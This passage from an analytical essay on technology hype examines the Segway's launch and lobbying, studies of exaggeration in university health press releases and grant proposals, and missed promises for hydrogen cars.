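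Sales stayed low but never collapsed. The Space Review, again citing Kemper, puts them at under 10,000 by the summer of 2004, and fewer than 24,000 Segways were in use five years after the launch, according to Scientific American's *Power Walker*. Roughly 116,000 of the 140,000 sales must therefore have come later, at some 8,000 a year. In 2003 a director of the company said investors could wait several years for financial success, "within reason". They did wait, and the Segway sold to small markets such as airport police, guided tours and golf courses.

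Institutional trials could go well without leading to an order. Associated Press' *Much-hyped invention’s a scooter* (2001) reported on launch day that the Postal Service planned to start with 20 machines on routes in New Hampshire and Florida. By June 2002 the Postal Service was running a test in six cities. A letter carrier in Oklahoma was delighted because the Segway carried her 35-pound load along an eight-mile route. Andy Grove, the chairman of Intel, had told Time that Segway's maker would be busy for five years if the Postal Service and FedEx equipped all their carriers, but the Postal Service never did.

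Seattle's water-meter readers tried out ten Segways, and an engineer there calculated that the benefits were more than twice the costs. The calculation compared the Segway with a petrol vehicle, the comparison most favourable to it. The city decided to buy five more but decided against a fleet. The police in Manchester, the company's home town, bought four and hardly used them, because mountain bikes were cheaper and lighter and had no battery to run down.

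### Who over-claimed?

Rotolo and colleagues use the Segway as their example of exaggerated claims about a technology's impact. They write that press releases before the launch claimed it would "change walking", but they give no reference, and the original is hard to trace. The phrase does not appear in IT World Canada's summary of the launch release, where the company says only that the device could go anywhere a pedestrian could walk. In a later joint release, Walt Disney World and Segway similarly promised that people could go farther and carry more "anywhere a person can walk". The closest public remark is Kamen's statement on television that the machine "kind of walks for you", quoted in Salon's *Segway's assault on walking* (2001).

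The timing is also odd, because before December 2001 the company was refusing to say what it had invented, and a press release about walking would have given the secret away. The quotation probably paraphrases things Kamen said at the launch or in private. In 1999 he had asked Kemper, "Who's gonna want to walk?" The incentive to over-claim exists whether or not the quotation is real, but the quotation should not count as evidence until someone produces the release.

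Time called the machine "wildly, if inadvertently, hyped", which is fair for the first eleven months. Kois leaked the proposal by mistake, Kamen was furious, and strangers started the rumours that it was a hovercraft. Kamen responded at once that he had "a promising project, but nothing of the earth-shattering nature" that people were imagining. On launch day the company's website still carried a statement that the rumours had far exceeded the device, according to eWeek (2001).

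Although those statements disowned the rumours, Kamen deliberately made bold forecasts of his own. He had told his employees that he had no doubt the machine would revolutionise the world. In Time's launch coverage, he predicted that it would do to the car what the car had done to the horse and buggy. He also said he would stake his reputation and his money on many people in many places getting around this way within ten years, and that he would be disappointed if the company ended up with only a few billion-dollar niche markets.

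The ten-year prediction is specific enough to judge by the evidence Kamen had in 2001. He had a working machine, a string of successful inventions and hundreds of happy test riders, but no market research, paying customers or tested price, and his managers had been unable to say who needed the product. That evidence justified hope and perhaps a good-sized trial, but not a forecast that he would stake his reputation on. The prediction was an over-claim, though a sincere one, since he had spent millions of his own money on the project and mortgaged his house for it.

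Kamen's comparison with the horse and buggy implied that the Segway would replace the car, as the car had replaced the horse. But he told the same reporter that nobody in a developed country would buy a Segway instead of a car.

Doerr over-claimed too, and the return on his firm's $38 million investment depended on other people's opinion of the company. Grove and Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, had seen the same machine and were unsure about it by the launch. Grove thought that consumers would be harder to win than companies. Bezos had earlier told Kamen that he would have no trouble selling such a revolutionary product, but he now told Time that walking was a superb way to get about and driving was good for long distances, so the question was whether there was any distance in between for which a Segway would be best.

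Kemper and Kois are harder to judge. Their proposal quoted real people and described a real machine, and they addressed it to editors, who are used to sales talk. The public saw it without that context, much as they would a grant application printed in a newspaper.

### What the expectations achieved

The clearest success was in law. Nearly every state barred motorised vehicles from pavements, and in most of them the Segway was technically a motor vehicle. The company feared that the product would fail if it was confined to the street, according to *Segway Rules Are Changing* (Steins, 2002). Its lobbyists began with the federal government. The road-safety agency decided that the Segway was not a motor vehicle, and the consumer-safety agency agreed to treat it as a consumer product. Together they invented a category for it, the "electric personal assistive mobility device". A bill in Congress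 to allow such devices on federally funded paths did not pass, but the company used it as a template for state bills.

The states changed their laws very quickly. New Jersey passed a law in the month of the launch. CBS News' *Making Way For The Segway* reported 24 such laws by June 2002, and there were more than 30 by the end of the summer, when the public still could not buy a Segway. MIT Technology Review's *The Best Segue for Segway* (2003) counted 33 states in April 2003. Rodier, Shaheen and Novick's *Improving Bay Area Rapid Transit (BART) District Connectivity and Access* (2004), a study for a planned rental trial in California, counted 40 states and the District of Columbia by October 2003. Four other states had no ban to lift.

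Governing's *Segway Rolls* compared the Segway legislation with a model bill on public-health emergencies that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had prepared for the states. Only six states had enacted the model bill by July 2002, even though the attacks of September 2001 had happened less than a year before. A bill about emergencies probably gives opponents more to object to than one about scooters, so the comparison exaggerates the Segway's advantage. But an analyst at the National Conference of State Legislatures told CBS News that she had seen nothing quite like it.

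This is a clear example of the constitutive role of expectations. Legislators changed the rules for a product with no customers because they expected it to reduce pollution, revive city centres and help elderly people get about. The lobbying was also cheap. The company had spent $741,000 by April 2002, and Governing described $1 million as a conservative estimate for the whole campaign. In California, the company spent less than $100,000 lobbying for pavement access, while the power company Pacific Gas and Electric spent $2.8 million on lobbying over the same period.

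It is harder to say how much of this was due to hype. The company hired leading lobbying firms in nearly every state. Many people took the phrase "assistive mobility device" to mean an electric wheelchair, and some people whose job was to track transport bills missed the legislation. Sessions were short, and opponents had little time to organise. The magazine Governing concluded that the product itself had won legislators over, because lobbyists let them ride it around their capitol rotundas. A Wisconsin representative joked that the state would have to outlaw the machine unless he got a turn. The Segway's fame surely helped to create the queue for those rides.

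Test rides persuaded legislators, as they had persuaded investors, and were equally weak evidence. A state senator in Pennsylvania said he had ridden a Segway and could assure anyone that it was safe. Gary Smith, an injury researcher at a children's hospital in Ohio, objected that no engineer would accept a quick joyride around a room as an adequate test of a motorised device. The senator had learned that riders did not fall off, but little about what would happen to a blind pedestrian on a crowded corner.

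City governments, which had to deal with the effects of the new laws, were more cautious. Thirty-one of the laws let local authorities restrict the machine, and by late 2003 about two dozen authorities had discussed doing so. San Francisco and La Mirada banned it from their pavements, and Healdsburg banned it from four blocks of its centre. Elsewhere the lobbying worked again, as in Davis, California, where officials dropped a proposed ban after three owners demonstrated the machine.

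The victory may also have limited the company to a small market. To be allowed on the pavement, the Segway had to count as a kind of pedestrian. Karl Ulrich, who taught product design at the Wharton School and had founded an electric bicycle and scooter company, told the Taipei Times that this presented the machine as a better way of walking. That implied trips of about a mile and a half to two miles, which he did not think was much of a niche.

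### Why so few people bought one

Kois came to believe that the hype had ruined the Segway's chances, because people had imagined the best invention in the world and then saw a scooter. William Sahlman, a Harvard professor who had invested in the company and helped it raise money, agreed that nothing could have lived up to such expectations. Time magazine had warned when the Segway was unveiled that people who saw it only on television might ask, "Is that all it is?"

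The Segway's price seems to explain its poor sales better than people's disappointment at the launch does. According to Governing, thousands of people were still trying to join a queue for one on the company's website months after it had been revealed to be a scooter. They then learned that it cost $5,000, enough to buy a used car. Ulrich estimated that the parts alone cost the company at least $1,500 per machine and that it could not sell this design for less than $3,000. He thought there might be a good market at $1,000.

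The Segway's duplicate motors and batteries protected riders from falls but raised its price and weight, and the extra weight shortened its range by draining the batteries faster. Owners could not easily swap in a fresh battery because DEKA had sealed the compartment against water. Ulrich added that cautious people would go only half the stated range, for fear of being stranded, and would not want to stand for more than ten or fifteen minutes.

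Pavement rules can explain only a small part of the early shortfall in Segway sales. IEEE Spectrum describes cities as an obstacle, and bans in San Francisco and New York did shut the Segway out of two dense cities that should have suited it. But sales were also dismal in the 40 states that had changed their laws for it.

The lack of a clear use mattered more. Herman Leonard, a professor of public management at Harvard, compared the Segway to an answer on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, where contestants must supply the question. He could not think what question the Segway answered. Healthy people could ride a bicycle. Kamen replied that something else was needed because bicycles had not filled American cities. But Americans might equally have preferred to drive or walk on short trips.

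The stair-climbing wheelchair that Johnson & Johnson sold as the iBOT from 2003 offers a rough test of how the Segway would have done without the publicity. It had the same inventor and balancing technology, but nobody built a message board to guess what it was. Johnson & Johnson invested $100 million in it and gave it up in 2009, which Slate attributes to its price. The comparison is loose because a medical device has different buyers and rules, but it suggests that Kamen's elegant and costly engineering could fail commercially even without hype.

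Public hype probably affected how people described the outcome more than the outcome itself. If a little-known company had sold 140,000 electric vehicles to police forces and tour operators, few people would have called it a flop. The hype inside the company did more damage. Kamen spent years believing that price did not matter, and because the machine was secret, nobody told him otherwise. He leased a 77,000-square-foot factory because of that belief. With ordinary market research, the company might have learned that the machine's $5,000 price was a problem while it could still change the design.

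### Cheap scooters and Ninebot

In the late 2010s, small electric vehicles spread through cities, mostly as rental scooters that people unlocked with a phone. IEEE Spectrum credits Kamen with foreseeing the need for them, and he did see that many city trips are too long to walk and too short to drive. But his forecast was about the Segway, which he hated to hear called a scooter, and the vehicles that succeeded lacked the feature he thought most important, self-balancing. They had one wheel in front of the other and relied on the rider to balance. This made them much simpler, and Slate puts the price of a Segway at about ten times that of a scooter. Renting also let curious people try a scooter without buying one.

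The laws that the company won did not obviously help later scooters either. The federal definition that many states copied covered only a "self-balancing, non-tandem wheeled device", which included the Segway but excluded ordinary scooters. When the scooter rental companies arrived, cities had to debate the use of pavements again.

The Segway company went through nine chief executives before Kamen sold it in 2009 to Jimi Heselden, a British businessman. Heselden died the next year when he rode a Segway off a cliff. In 2015 Ninebot, a Beijing firm that Segway had accused of infringing its patents, bought the company. Ninebot put the Segway name on cheaper vehicles, and by 2021 it was making many of the rental scooters on American streets, including those of Bird and Lime. In its last years the original Segway brought in about 1.5% of the company's profit, and Ninebot stopped making it in 2020.

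## University press releases about health research

Hype about health research is easier to study than the praise for the Segway before its launch, which people had nothing to check against. When a university announces a medical finding, there is usually a published paper, so researchers can compare the paper, the press release and the news story to see where a claim was exaggerated. A group at Cardiff University has done this for well over a thousand press releases.

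### How a caveat gets lost

Brown (2003), in *Hope Against Hype*, calls press releases "points of translation", where scientists turn laboratory work into something the public can use. In the laboratory, researchers argue about whether a device works and what else might explain a result. When they publish, they have settled on a main explanation but usually keep some qualifications. In the press release they drop most of these and write of a "breakthrough" or "the first". Science correspondents often have little time to question what they receive. Brown concludes that the media can no longer be given all the blame, because researchers help produce the hype.

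A hypothetical study shows how a finding can be exaggerated without anyone lying. Epidemiologists follow 20,000 adults for ten years and find that wine drinkers develop a certain cancer more often. The wine drinkers also smoke more, and the statistics may not fully correct for that. In the paper, the researchers write that wine "is associated with" the cancer and spend a paragraph on smoking. The university's press officer has room for 400 words, so she writes that wine "can increase" the risk and leaves out the smoking. The lead researcher thinks this is close enough and approves it. A reporter with an hour to file hasn't read the paper, so he doesn't know about the smoking, and he shortens the claim to "wine increases cancer risk".

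Researchers can also overstate their findings in the paper itself, before a press officer sees it. In *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020) estimated that 40% of 168 papers based on observational data made causal claims. *Scientific publications that use promotional language in the abstract receive more citations* (Stavrova, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis of psychiatry trials in which 30% of the abstracts exaggerated what the full papers reported.

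Companies sometimes include caveats in press releases for legal reasons. American law gives them some protection from lawsuits by disappointed investors if they warn that their "forward-looking" statements might not come true. In January 2000 the parent company of Celera Genomics, a gene-sequencing business, ended a press release with a long warning of this kind, which listed risks such as the lack of any precedent for its business plan. Because the warning came below the main story, it probably protected the company more than it informed readers.

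Patients have more at stake than most readers. In a discussion group that Brown ran with Mike Michael, a man with Parkinson's disease said people kept asking him whether he had heard about the latest breakthrough. He would read about it and then never hear of it again. Another member wanted scientists to delay general announcements until a treatment was 12 to 18 months from use.

### 462 press releases compared with their papers

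For *The association between exaggeration in health related science news* (2014), Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues collected 462 press releases that twenty leading British universities issued in 2011 about published health research, along with the papers and 668 news stories. Coding each set of documents took three to four hours.

The researchers took each paper as the baseline and looked for advice, causal claims and inferences about humans that went beyond it. They graded advice on four levels, from none to explicit advice to the public, and graded the main claim of observational studies on a seven-point scale. "Drinking wine is associated with increased cancer rates" was low on the scale, "might increase cancer risk" was higher and "increases cancer risk" was at the top. For studies of animals, cells or computer simulations, they noted whether the text implied that the subjects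 were people. A release about "a pregnant woman's stress" would count as exaggerated if the study was on rats and the paper made no such claim.

| Type of exaggeration | Releases that went beyond the paper | News that did so after an exaggerated release | News that did so after other releases | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 40% | 58% | 17% | 6.5 |
| Causal claims from correlations | 33% | 81% | 18% | 20 |
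| Inference from animals to humans | 36% | 86% | 10% | 56 |

The odds of an event are the number of times it happens divided by the number of times it does not. When a release exaggerated a causal claim, 81 of every 100 news stories did so too and 19 did not, which gives odds of about 4.3. After other releases, the odds were 18 to 82, or about 0.22. The odds ratio is the first figure divided by the second, or roughly 20. Exaggerated stories were four and a half times as common after exaggerated releases (81% against 18%), not 20 times. Likewise, the odds ratio for animal studies was 56, but exaggeration was about nine times as common. The odds ratio of 56 is also very uncertain, with a margin of error from 15 to 211, because it is based on only 115 stories.

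At these rates, about 105 of the 261 stories about observational studies exaggerated the causal claim, and about 75 of those followed a release that had already done so, which means journalists passed on much more exaggeration than they added. Sumner and colleagues place most of the responsibility on scientists rather than press officers, because scientists help to draft most university releases and approve them before they go out. They see competition between universities as the underlying cause.

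The comparison cannot prove that the releases caused the exaggeration in the news, because press officers and journalists may have independently exaggerated the same papers. It also measures exaggeration against the paper, not the evidence. A release that repeated a paper's overstated findings would therefore count as accurate, and a reasonable release about an overly cautious paper would count as exaggerated.

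The seven-point scale also made finer distinctions than readers do. The Cardiff group later found that readers do not consistently treat "might increase" as stronger than "associated with". When the group reanalysed the 2011 releases and counted only direct causal claims and "can cause" as overstatements, the share that overstated causes fell from 33% to 19%. The link between releases and news remained strong.

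Inferences from animals to humans most resemble technology hype, because readers may take them to mean that a treatment is coming. Sumner and colleagues cite an estimate that fewer than one in ten animal studies ever leads to a use in patients.

Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019), in *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases*, repeated the study with 348 releases that the same universities issued in 2014 and 2015. The results for causal claims were almost identical to those of the original study. After an exaggerated release, 82% of news stories exaggerated, compared with 16% after other releases. For animal studies the figures were 72% and 9%. The earlier link did not recur for advice, which 49% of news stories exaggerated when the release had done so and 60% when it had not. The coding may explain this, because a press officer who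 reported a health benefit of chocolate and sensibly added that people should not eat too much would have counted as exaggerating.

### Whether exaggeration wins coverage

The 2011 sample gave no clear evidence that exaggeration helps universities get into the news. Of the releases with exaggerated causal claims, 57% led to at least one news story, compared with 50% of the others. The figures were 59% and 52% for exaggerated advice, and 50% and 43% for exaggerated claims from animal studies. None of these differences was statistically significant. The margins of error ranged from a modest loss of coverage to a gain of more than 20 percentage points, so the study does not rule out a meaningful increase in coverage.

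This research is one of the few direct tests of the argument that overpromising is rewarded. In the hypothetical race between two teams, the team that inflated its claim won the whole prize, but real press officers who exaggerated gained a small advantage at best.

Later studies mostly agree. In *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2016) examined 534 releases from journals such as *The Lancet* and *Nature*. Releases with exaggerated causal claims got coverage more often than the others (66% against 49%, a difference that was not quite significant), but releases with exaggerated advice got coverage less often (34% against 53%). In the university and journal samples combined, 60% of releases with exaggerated causal claims got coverage, compared with 49% of the others. That gap could be due to chance, but it is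 large enough that a press officer might reasonably care about it. In the 2014 and 2015 releases, there was almost no gap for causal claims.

The main exception is a Dutch study by Schat and colleagues, which Bratton and colleagues describe as the best independent check on the British work. It covered 129 university releases from 2015 and found that exaggerated ones were 1.5 times as likely as the others to get into the news. The confidence interval ran from 1.02 to 2.04, so the result is barely distinguishable from no effect.

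In all these comparisons, the exaggerated releases were about different papers from the others. If press officers exaggerate most when a study is dull, exaggeration could be helping releases get news coverage even though the figures show no effect. An experiment avoided this problem by giving trainee journalists releases that were identical except for the strength of the causal claim and the presence of a caveat. Neither affected which stories they picked. The trainees said they chose mainly by the appeal of the topic and the size of the audience.

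Press officers may still exaggerate if they believe it works. Similarly, they may leave out caveats because they believe caveats reduce coverage. Only about one in seven releases in the combined university and journal samples had a caveat about its causal claim, although releases with caveats did not get less coverage.

Some exaggeration had little to do with publicity. Researchers and press officers told the Cardiff group that they sometimes described animal research in human terms to avoid revealing where the animals were kept. Most of the universities later signed an agreement to be open about animal research, and the share of releases that exaggerated what animal findings meant for humans fell from 36% to 21%. The agreement is a likely cause of the drop.

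### A trial with nine press offices

The Cardiff group then tried changing the releases in *Claims of causality in health news* (Adams, Challenger and colleagues, 2019). Nine British press offices at journals, universities and funders sent in their health releases just before publication, and the researchers randomly assigned 312 releases to four groups. For one group, they suggested wording that matched the evidence, such as "may increase" for an observational study and "increases" for an experiment. For another, they suggested a sentence on whether the study could show cause and effect. A third group got both suggestions, and a control group got an irrelevant change, such as "drink" for "beverage". The press offices could refuse any of the changes.

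The stricter of the researchers' two analyses compared the 2,257 resulting news stories by randomised group, whether or not a press office had accepted the changes. It found that 56% of news headlines matched the evidence when the researchers had set out to correct the release's wording, and 52% when they had not. For the stories' main claims, the figures were 62% and 60%, a difference that could easily be chance. The difference in headlines is fragile because it came from the group that got both suggestions. When the researchers had tried to correct only the wording, 49% of headlines matched, slightly fewer than in the control group.

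Ignoring the trial groups and comparing the final releases by their content showed much larger differences than comparing the groups did. Headlines matched the evidence in 60% of news stories when the release's headline did, and in 32% when it did not. When a release included an explanation of whether the study could show cause and effect, 20% of the stories did too, compared with under 1% otherwise. But this comparison is observational, and the trial was meant to improve on that kind of evidence. Press officers who write careful releases may also work on different studies or deal with more careful reporters.

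The randomised comparison was weak because the researchers changed few of the press releases. They set out to correct the wording of 144 releases, but 55 already matched the evidence and 30 made no causal claim. Press offices accepted corrections to 35 of the remaining 59 and rejected them for the other 24. As a result, 91% of main claims matched the evidence in the groups with corrections, compared with 82% in the groups without them. With such a small difference, any plausible effect on the news would have been hard to detect.

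The trial could not settle whether caution reduces news coverage, because the releases in the groups with corrections were worded too much like those in the groups without them. When the groups were compared as randomised, 55% of releases in both sets got into the news. Releases that contained a statement about cause and effect were covered more often than those without one (66% against 52%), but press officers may have felt free to add the statement when they knew a story would get coverage.

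The press offices had apparently become more careful before the trial began. Fewer than 10% of their 2014 and 2015 releases about observational studies had a caveat about causation, compared with more than 30% of the drafts they submitted for the trial. Bratton and colleagues found that causal overstatement in university and *BMJ* releases fell from 28% in the first half of 2014 to 13% in the first half of 2015, just after the *BMJ* had published the original study. They caution that 2014 may have been a bad year, which is a fair worry because the rate in 2011 was 19%.

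### Promotional words in grants and papers

Exaggeration can help researchers win grants as well as press coverage, and they usually need the grants more. In *Trends in the Use of Promotional Language (Hype) in Abstracts*, Millar, Batalo and Budgell (2022) analysed 901,717 abstracts of projects that the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, funded between 1985 and 2020. They found 139 adjectives that had changed in frequency and that a writer could often delete or replace with a neutral word without losing information. Among them were "novel", "critical", "groundbreaking" and "unmet".

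Of these words, 130 became more common and only nine less so. Together they rose from about 6,000 to 13,000 per million words. The share of abstracts containing at least one of them rose from 72% in 1985 to 97% in 2020. Percentage increases for single words can be misleading. "Sustainable" rose by 25,157%, but it had appeared only once in 1985.

This is good evidence that applicants changed how they write, but weaker evidence that they over-claim more. Millar and colleagues counted an adjective as promotional if more than 30% of its uses were, so many uses of these adjectives may have been neutral. A method described as novel may also actually be novel. The NIH tells reviewers to score "innovation" and "significance", so applicants have good reason to use such words.

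The NIH archive holds only successful applications, so it cannot show whether promotional words help win funding. For *Promotional language and the adoption of innovative ideas in science*, Peng, Qiu and colleagues (2024) also obtained rejected applications. They counted the same 139 words in 13,520 proposals to the Novo Nordisk Foundation in Denmark and 3,210 proposals from one American university to the NIH and the National Science Foundation. A typical proposal had one promotional word in every hundred.

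At the Danish foundation, each additional promotional word per hundred, or about 29 more in a proposal of average length, was associated with 46% higher odds of funding. For a typical proposal, that corresponds to a rise in the chance of funding from about 15% to about 20%. As promotional words increased from almost none to about two per hundred, the chance rose from 11% to 21%. In the American proposals, each additional promotional word per hundred was associated with about 34% higher odds. A follow-up, *Use of Promotional Language in Grant Applications and Grant Success*, examined more than 11,000 biomedical applications and found that the odds could be over 50% higher.

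Peng and colleagues adjusted for the applicant's age, earlier citations and previous grants, among other things, but the words may still not have caused the success. Some of them describe real advantages, since a team that calls itself "experienced" and "international" may be both. Applicants with a strong project may write about it more confidently, and those who know what wording reviewers like may also know which projects they prefer to fund.

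Peng and colleagues suggest that the words partly reflect real innovation, because proposals with more of them also cited more unusual combinations of earlier work. But this cannot explain the funding result, since proposals that cited more unusual combinations were no more likely to win a grant.

Peng and colleagues also used software to replace the promotional words with neutral ones, so that a "revolutionary innovation" became a "different innovation". A language-analysis program then scored how positive each proposal sounded. Replacing all the promotional words lowered the score for about nine in ten of the American proposals, but no reviewer read the altered versions. The positivity score also did not predict funding once the researchers accounted for the number of promotional words, which is odd if those words work by making a proposal sound positive. A better test would give reviewers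 the same proposal in plain and promotional versions.

*Promotional Language (Hype) in Abstracts of Publications* suggests that researchers reuse promotional wording from successful grant applications, which can each take 20 to 34 days to write, in their papers. Stavrova and colleagues counted promotional words in 136,615 abstracts published in *Nature*, *Science* and *PNAS* between 1991 and 2023. Each additional promotional word per hundred was associated with 9% more citations a year and 5% more online mentions, after adjusting for subject, journal, year and other factors. The association was at least as strong for men as for women, so promotional language did not narrow the citation gap between them.

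These links with attention are clearer than any in the press release studies, but the two kinds of study measure different things, since someone can call a finding "remarkable" without overstating it or overstate it in plain words. Important papers may also attract both strong adjectives and citations. Researchers wrote nearly all of these papers and proposals before chatbots were in common use, so the results may not hold for text drafted with language models.

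### Why quantum physicists say they exaggerate

Researchers' own accounts help explain what they think they gain from hype. For *Hype in Science Communication*, Soto-Sanfiel, Chong and Latorre (2023) held five focus groups in late 2022 with 24 physicists working in the United Arab Emirates. Their field includes quantum computing, which uses quantum effects to calculate and has attracted large investments from companies such as Google and IBM.

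Most of the physicists named scientists as the main source of hype, and most admitted adding some to their own papers, usually for funding. One said the funding system "kind of forces you into twisting a little bit your story". Another thought that a professor who wants a grant "has to jump on the hype train". Senior physicists, whose careers were secure, objected most strongly to hype, while younger ones tended to accept it as part of the job.

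They also said they were more optimistic with outsiders than among themselves, where they might agree that a result was 20 years away and not five. One said that physicists tell outsiders an algorithm will definitely work when they only think it might. Another described believing that something would take ten years, promising it for next year, and then asking for one more year. Such promises are over-claims by any standard, and less forgivable than Kamen's forecasts for the Segway, because the speakers privately expected something else.

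Several feared that the money would disappear if they failed to deliver, and some worried that it was already going to a few fashionable topics at the expense of others. Not all of them saw themselves as victims, and one wondered whether people who help to create hype can call themselves that.

The 24 participants were from one field and one country, and all but two were men. The three researchers recruited them through their own contacts, and one of the three works at a quantum research centre in the Emirates. People in a group may also prefer to blame the system for things they chose to do. Their comments are good evidence that some scientists knowingly exaggerate and believe they have to, but the participants could not know whether being more candid would have lost them their grants.

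Some scientists resisted the hype. One physicist gave up trying to stop an employer's very aggressive publicity staff and checked their wording instead, so that an article might be hyped but would contain "not a single false sentence". Another refused to let the marketing team exaggerate his group's result, and the team never published the press release.

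## Hydrogen cars and their roadmaps

Carmakers that promoted hydrogen cars in the late 1990s had to convince more groups than a scientist who exaggerates a result, who needs only a funder or a reporter to believe it. Fuel companies, governments and other carmakers all had to be convinced at about the same time, because nobody could use the cars until there were places to fill them. The carmakers tried to convince them largely by naming dates. They announced when the cars would go on sale, and governments published roadmaps that set performance targets for particular years.

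### Why cars and filling stations wait for each other

A fuel-cell car is an electric car that makes its own electricity. Hydrogen flows from a high-pressure tank to one side of a thin membrane, where a platinum catalyst separates it into protons and electrons. The membrane lets only the protons through. The electrons travel around it through a circuit, where they power the motor. On the far side, the protons and electrons combine with oxygen from the air to make water. One cell produces less than a volt, so a car needs a stack of several hundred.

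A hydrogen car emits only water vapour, and a driver can fill it in a few minutes. But most producers make hydrogen from natural gas, which releases carbon dioxide. Making it from water with electricity is cleaner but wasteful. Of every 100 units of electricity, roughly 70 end up in the hydrogen. Compressing the gas can use up to a fifth of that, and the fuel cell turns about half of the rest back into electricity, so the motor gets fewer than 30 units. A battery car's motor gets around 80.

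Drivers will not buy hydrogen cars until there are enough stations, and fuel companies will not build stations until there are enough cars. Bento (2015), in *Investment in the infrastructure for hydrogen passenger cars*, put the price of a station at about $1 million in Europe, $1 million to $2 million in the United States and $5 million to $6 million in Japan. A company that spends $1.5 million on a station and wants the money back in ten years needs $150,000 a year on top of what it pays for the hydrogen. That is $150 a year from each customer if the station has a thousand regular customers, but $5,000 if it has thirty.

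Bento cites an estimate that the production plants, delivery and stations to supply 16 million hydrogen cars in Europe would cost €60 billion, or €3,750 per car. That cost is tolerable with enough cars on the road, but investors have to pay much of it before the cars arrive and cannot get it back if they never do. Each company therefore acts on what it expects the others to do, so a believable announcement by one gives the others a reason to start.

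### Prototypes and launch dates

The first wave of enthusiasm for hydrogen came in the 1970s, when a group of scientists proposed an entire economy that would run on hydrogen made with nuclear power. The idea never got beyond a concept. In *Imagining a hydrogen economy*, Frowijn, Baneke and Kramer (2025) date a second wave from the mid-1990s to the late 2000s and a third from the late 2010s. Carmakers led the second wave, presenting the fuel-cell car as the car of the future. They drew attention to its clean exhaust, while the fossil fuels used to make hydrogen received much less attention.

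According to Bento, the excitement began largely with strong statements from Daimler that it would have hydrogen cars on the market in 2004. Honda, Toyota and General Motors followed with similar ones. Soon afterwards the carmakers postponed the launch and blamed technical problems, the cost of fuel cells and the lack of filling stations.

The cost problem was foreseeable. *Competing technologies and the struggle towards a new dominant design* (Hekkert and van den Hoed, 2006) cites a 2000 estimate by the consultancy Arthur D. Little for the US Department of Energy. It put the cost of a fuel-cell system at $324 per kilowatt, even if a factory made 500,000 a year, compared with $25 to $35 for a petrol engine. Even in mass production, the fuel cell would therefore have cost about ten times as much as a petrol engine. The cars that Honda delivered to the Japanese government in late 2002 cost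 an estimated $1 million each. On the evidence available at the time, promising ordinary sales in 2004 was an over-claim, though a carmaker could honestly have promised a few demonstration cars.

Meanwhile, carmakers showed prototypes to the public. Bakker and van Lente (2009) argue in *Fuelling or Charging Expectations?* that engineers build a prototype to find out whether the parts work together, and the company then exhibits it at motor shows to persuade outsiders that it takes pollution seriously and has chosen the right technology. Suppliers learn from the prototype what the carmaker may want to buy, and regulators see evidence of effort. The company can do all this without saying anything false, but a smooth drive around a show ground doesn't establish whether a factory could make the car for $30,000, just as the Segway's test rides didn't establish who would pay $5,000 for one.

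Bakker and van Lente tracked these expectations by listing hydrogen and battery prototypes built since the 1960s. Both kinds multiplied in the mid-1990s. At the end of the decade, battery cars nearly vanished from carmakers' plans while hydrogen cars increased rapidly. The hydrogen surge ended abruptly in 2006, and battery cars came back. The online searches used to compile the list probably missed many older prototypes, but that cannot explain why hydrogen models became scarcer in the last years it covered.

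Carmakers also came to agree on what a hydrogen car should be. Early designs burned hydrogen in an ordinary engine, stored it as a very cold liquid, absorbed it in metal powder or made it on board from methanol. Later ones nearly all had a fuel cell and a tank of compressed gas. In *Dominance in the prototyping phase. The case of hydrogen passenger cars*, Bakker, Meeus and van Lente (2012) call this herding and attribute it to shared expectations and pressure from regulators. Settling on one design did little to make hydrogen cars more convincing, because lithium-ion batteries were improving at the same time.

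Regulatory pressure came above all from California. In 1990 the state ordered large carmakers to make zero-emission cars 2% of their sales from 1998 and 10% by 2003, with fines of several thousand dollars for each car not sold. Officials had battery cars in mind. In 1996 they dropped the early quota, in 1998 they cut the 10% to 4% and allowed very clean conventional cars to fill the gap, and in 2001 they cut it to 2%. In 2003 they delayed the start to 2005 and let carmakers meet their obligation by selling a small number of fuel-cell cars by 2008, so a company could promise hydrogen cars instead of selling many battery cars soon.

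Carmakers also had a reason not to sound too confident. Bento reports that they issued both over-optimistic and modest announcements within the same year. He cites Bakker's suggestion that the modest ones may have been meant to discourage California and Europe from deciding the technology was ready and tightening their rules. In terms of Van Lente's cycle, the carmakers wanted the benefits of the promise without the requirement. The suggestion fits the timing, but nobody has shown that the companies planned it, and ordinary disagreement between a firm's engineers and its publicity staff would produce much the same mix of announcements.

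In 2009 the American energy secretary, Steven Chu, tried to cut most of the government's funding for hydrogen cars. He said the cars needed four miracles, while saints needed only three. Congress restored much of the money.

### Eight promises with dates

The promises in the table below come from speeches, government orders and plans, and company statements, except for the launch date of 2004, which Bento reports. World sales for 2022 and 2023 come from Frowijn and colleagues. The number of vehicles in use comes from *Global Hydrogen Review 2026* (2026), the annual survey by the International Energy Agency (IEA). *Hyundai Leads the Charge in Hydrogen Vehicle Sales in South Korea* (Linders, 2026) gives the Korean figure. The latest count of American stations comes from *Toyota Mirai нового модельного года* (Сечнев, 2026), a Russian motoring magazine's report on the newest version of Toyota's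 hydrogen car.

| Year of promise | Promise | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Late 1990s | Daimler and others: hydrogen cars on the market in 2004 | Postponed |
| 2003 | President George W. Bush: a child born that day could have a hydrogen car as a first car | Americans had bought or leased fewer than 10,000 when those children turned 16 |
| 2004 | Governor of California: hydrogen within reach of every Californian by 2010 | Fewer than ten public stations in 2010 |
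| 2004 | US Department of Energy: mass-produced fuel-cell systems at $45 per kilowatt by 2010 and $30 by 2015 | Estimated at $51 in 2010 and $53 in 2015 |
| 2009 | Leading carmakers: a few hundred thousand fuel-cell cars, starting in 2015 | Almost 130,000 hydrogen vehicles of all kinds in use at the end of 2025 |
| 2015 | Toyota: sales of more than 30,000 a year from around 2020 | All makers together sold 20,700 in 2022 and 14,415 in 2023 |
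| 2018 | Governor of California: 200 stations by 2025 | 37 public stations in December 2026 |
| 2019 | South Korea: 67,000 hydrogen vehicles on its roads by 2022 | Hyundai's total Korean sales reached 50,262 in October 2026 |

These failures differ in kind. Four years after its deadline, South Korea had reached three-quarters of its target. Its plan looks optimistic, but the government did fund it. The Department of Energy narrowly missed its 2010 target. It had estimated the cost of a fuel-cell system at $275 per kilowatt in 2002, so engineers had cut the cost by about four-fifths in eight years. California fell far short of its promises about stations.

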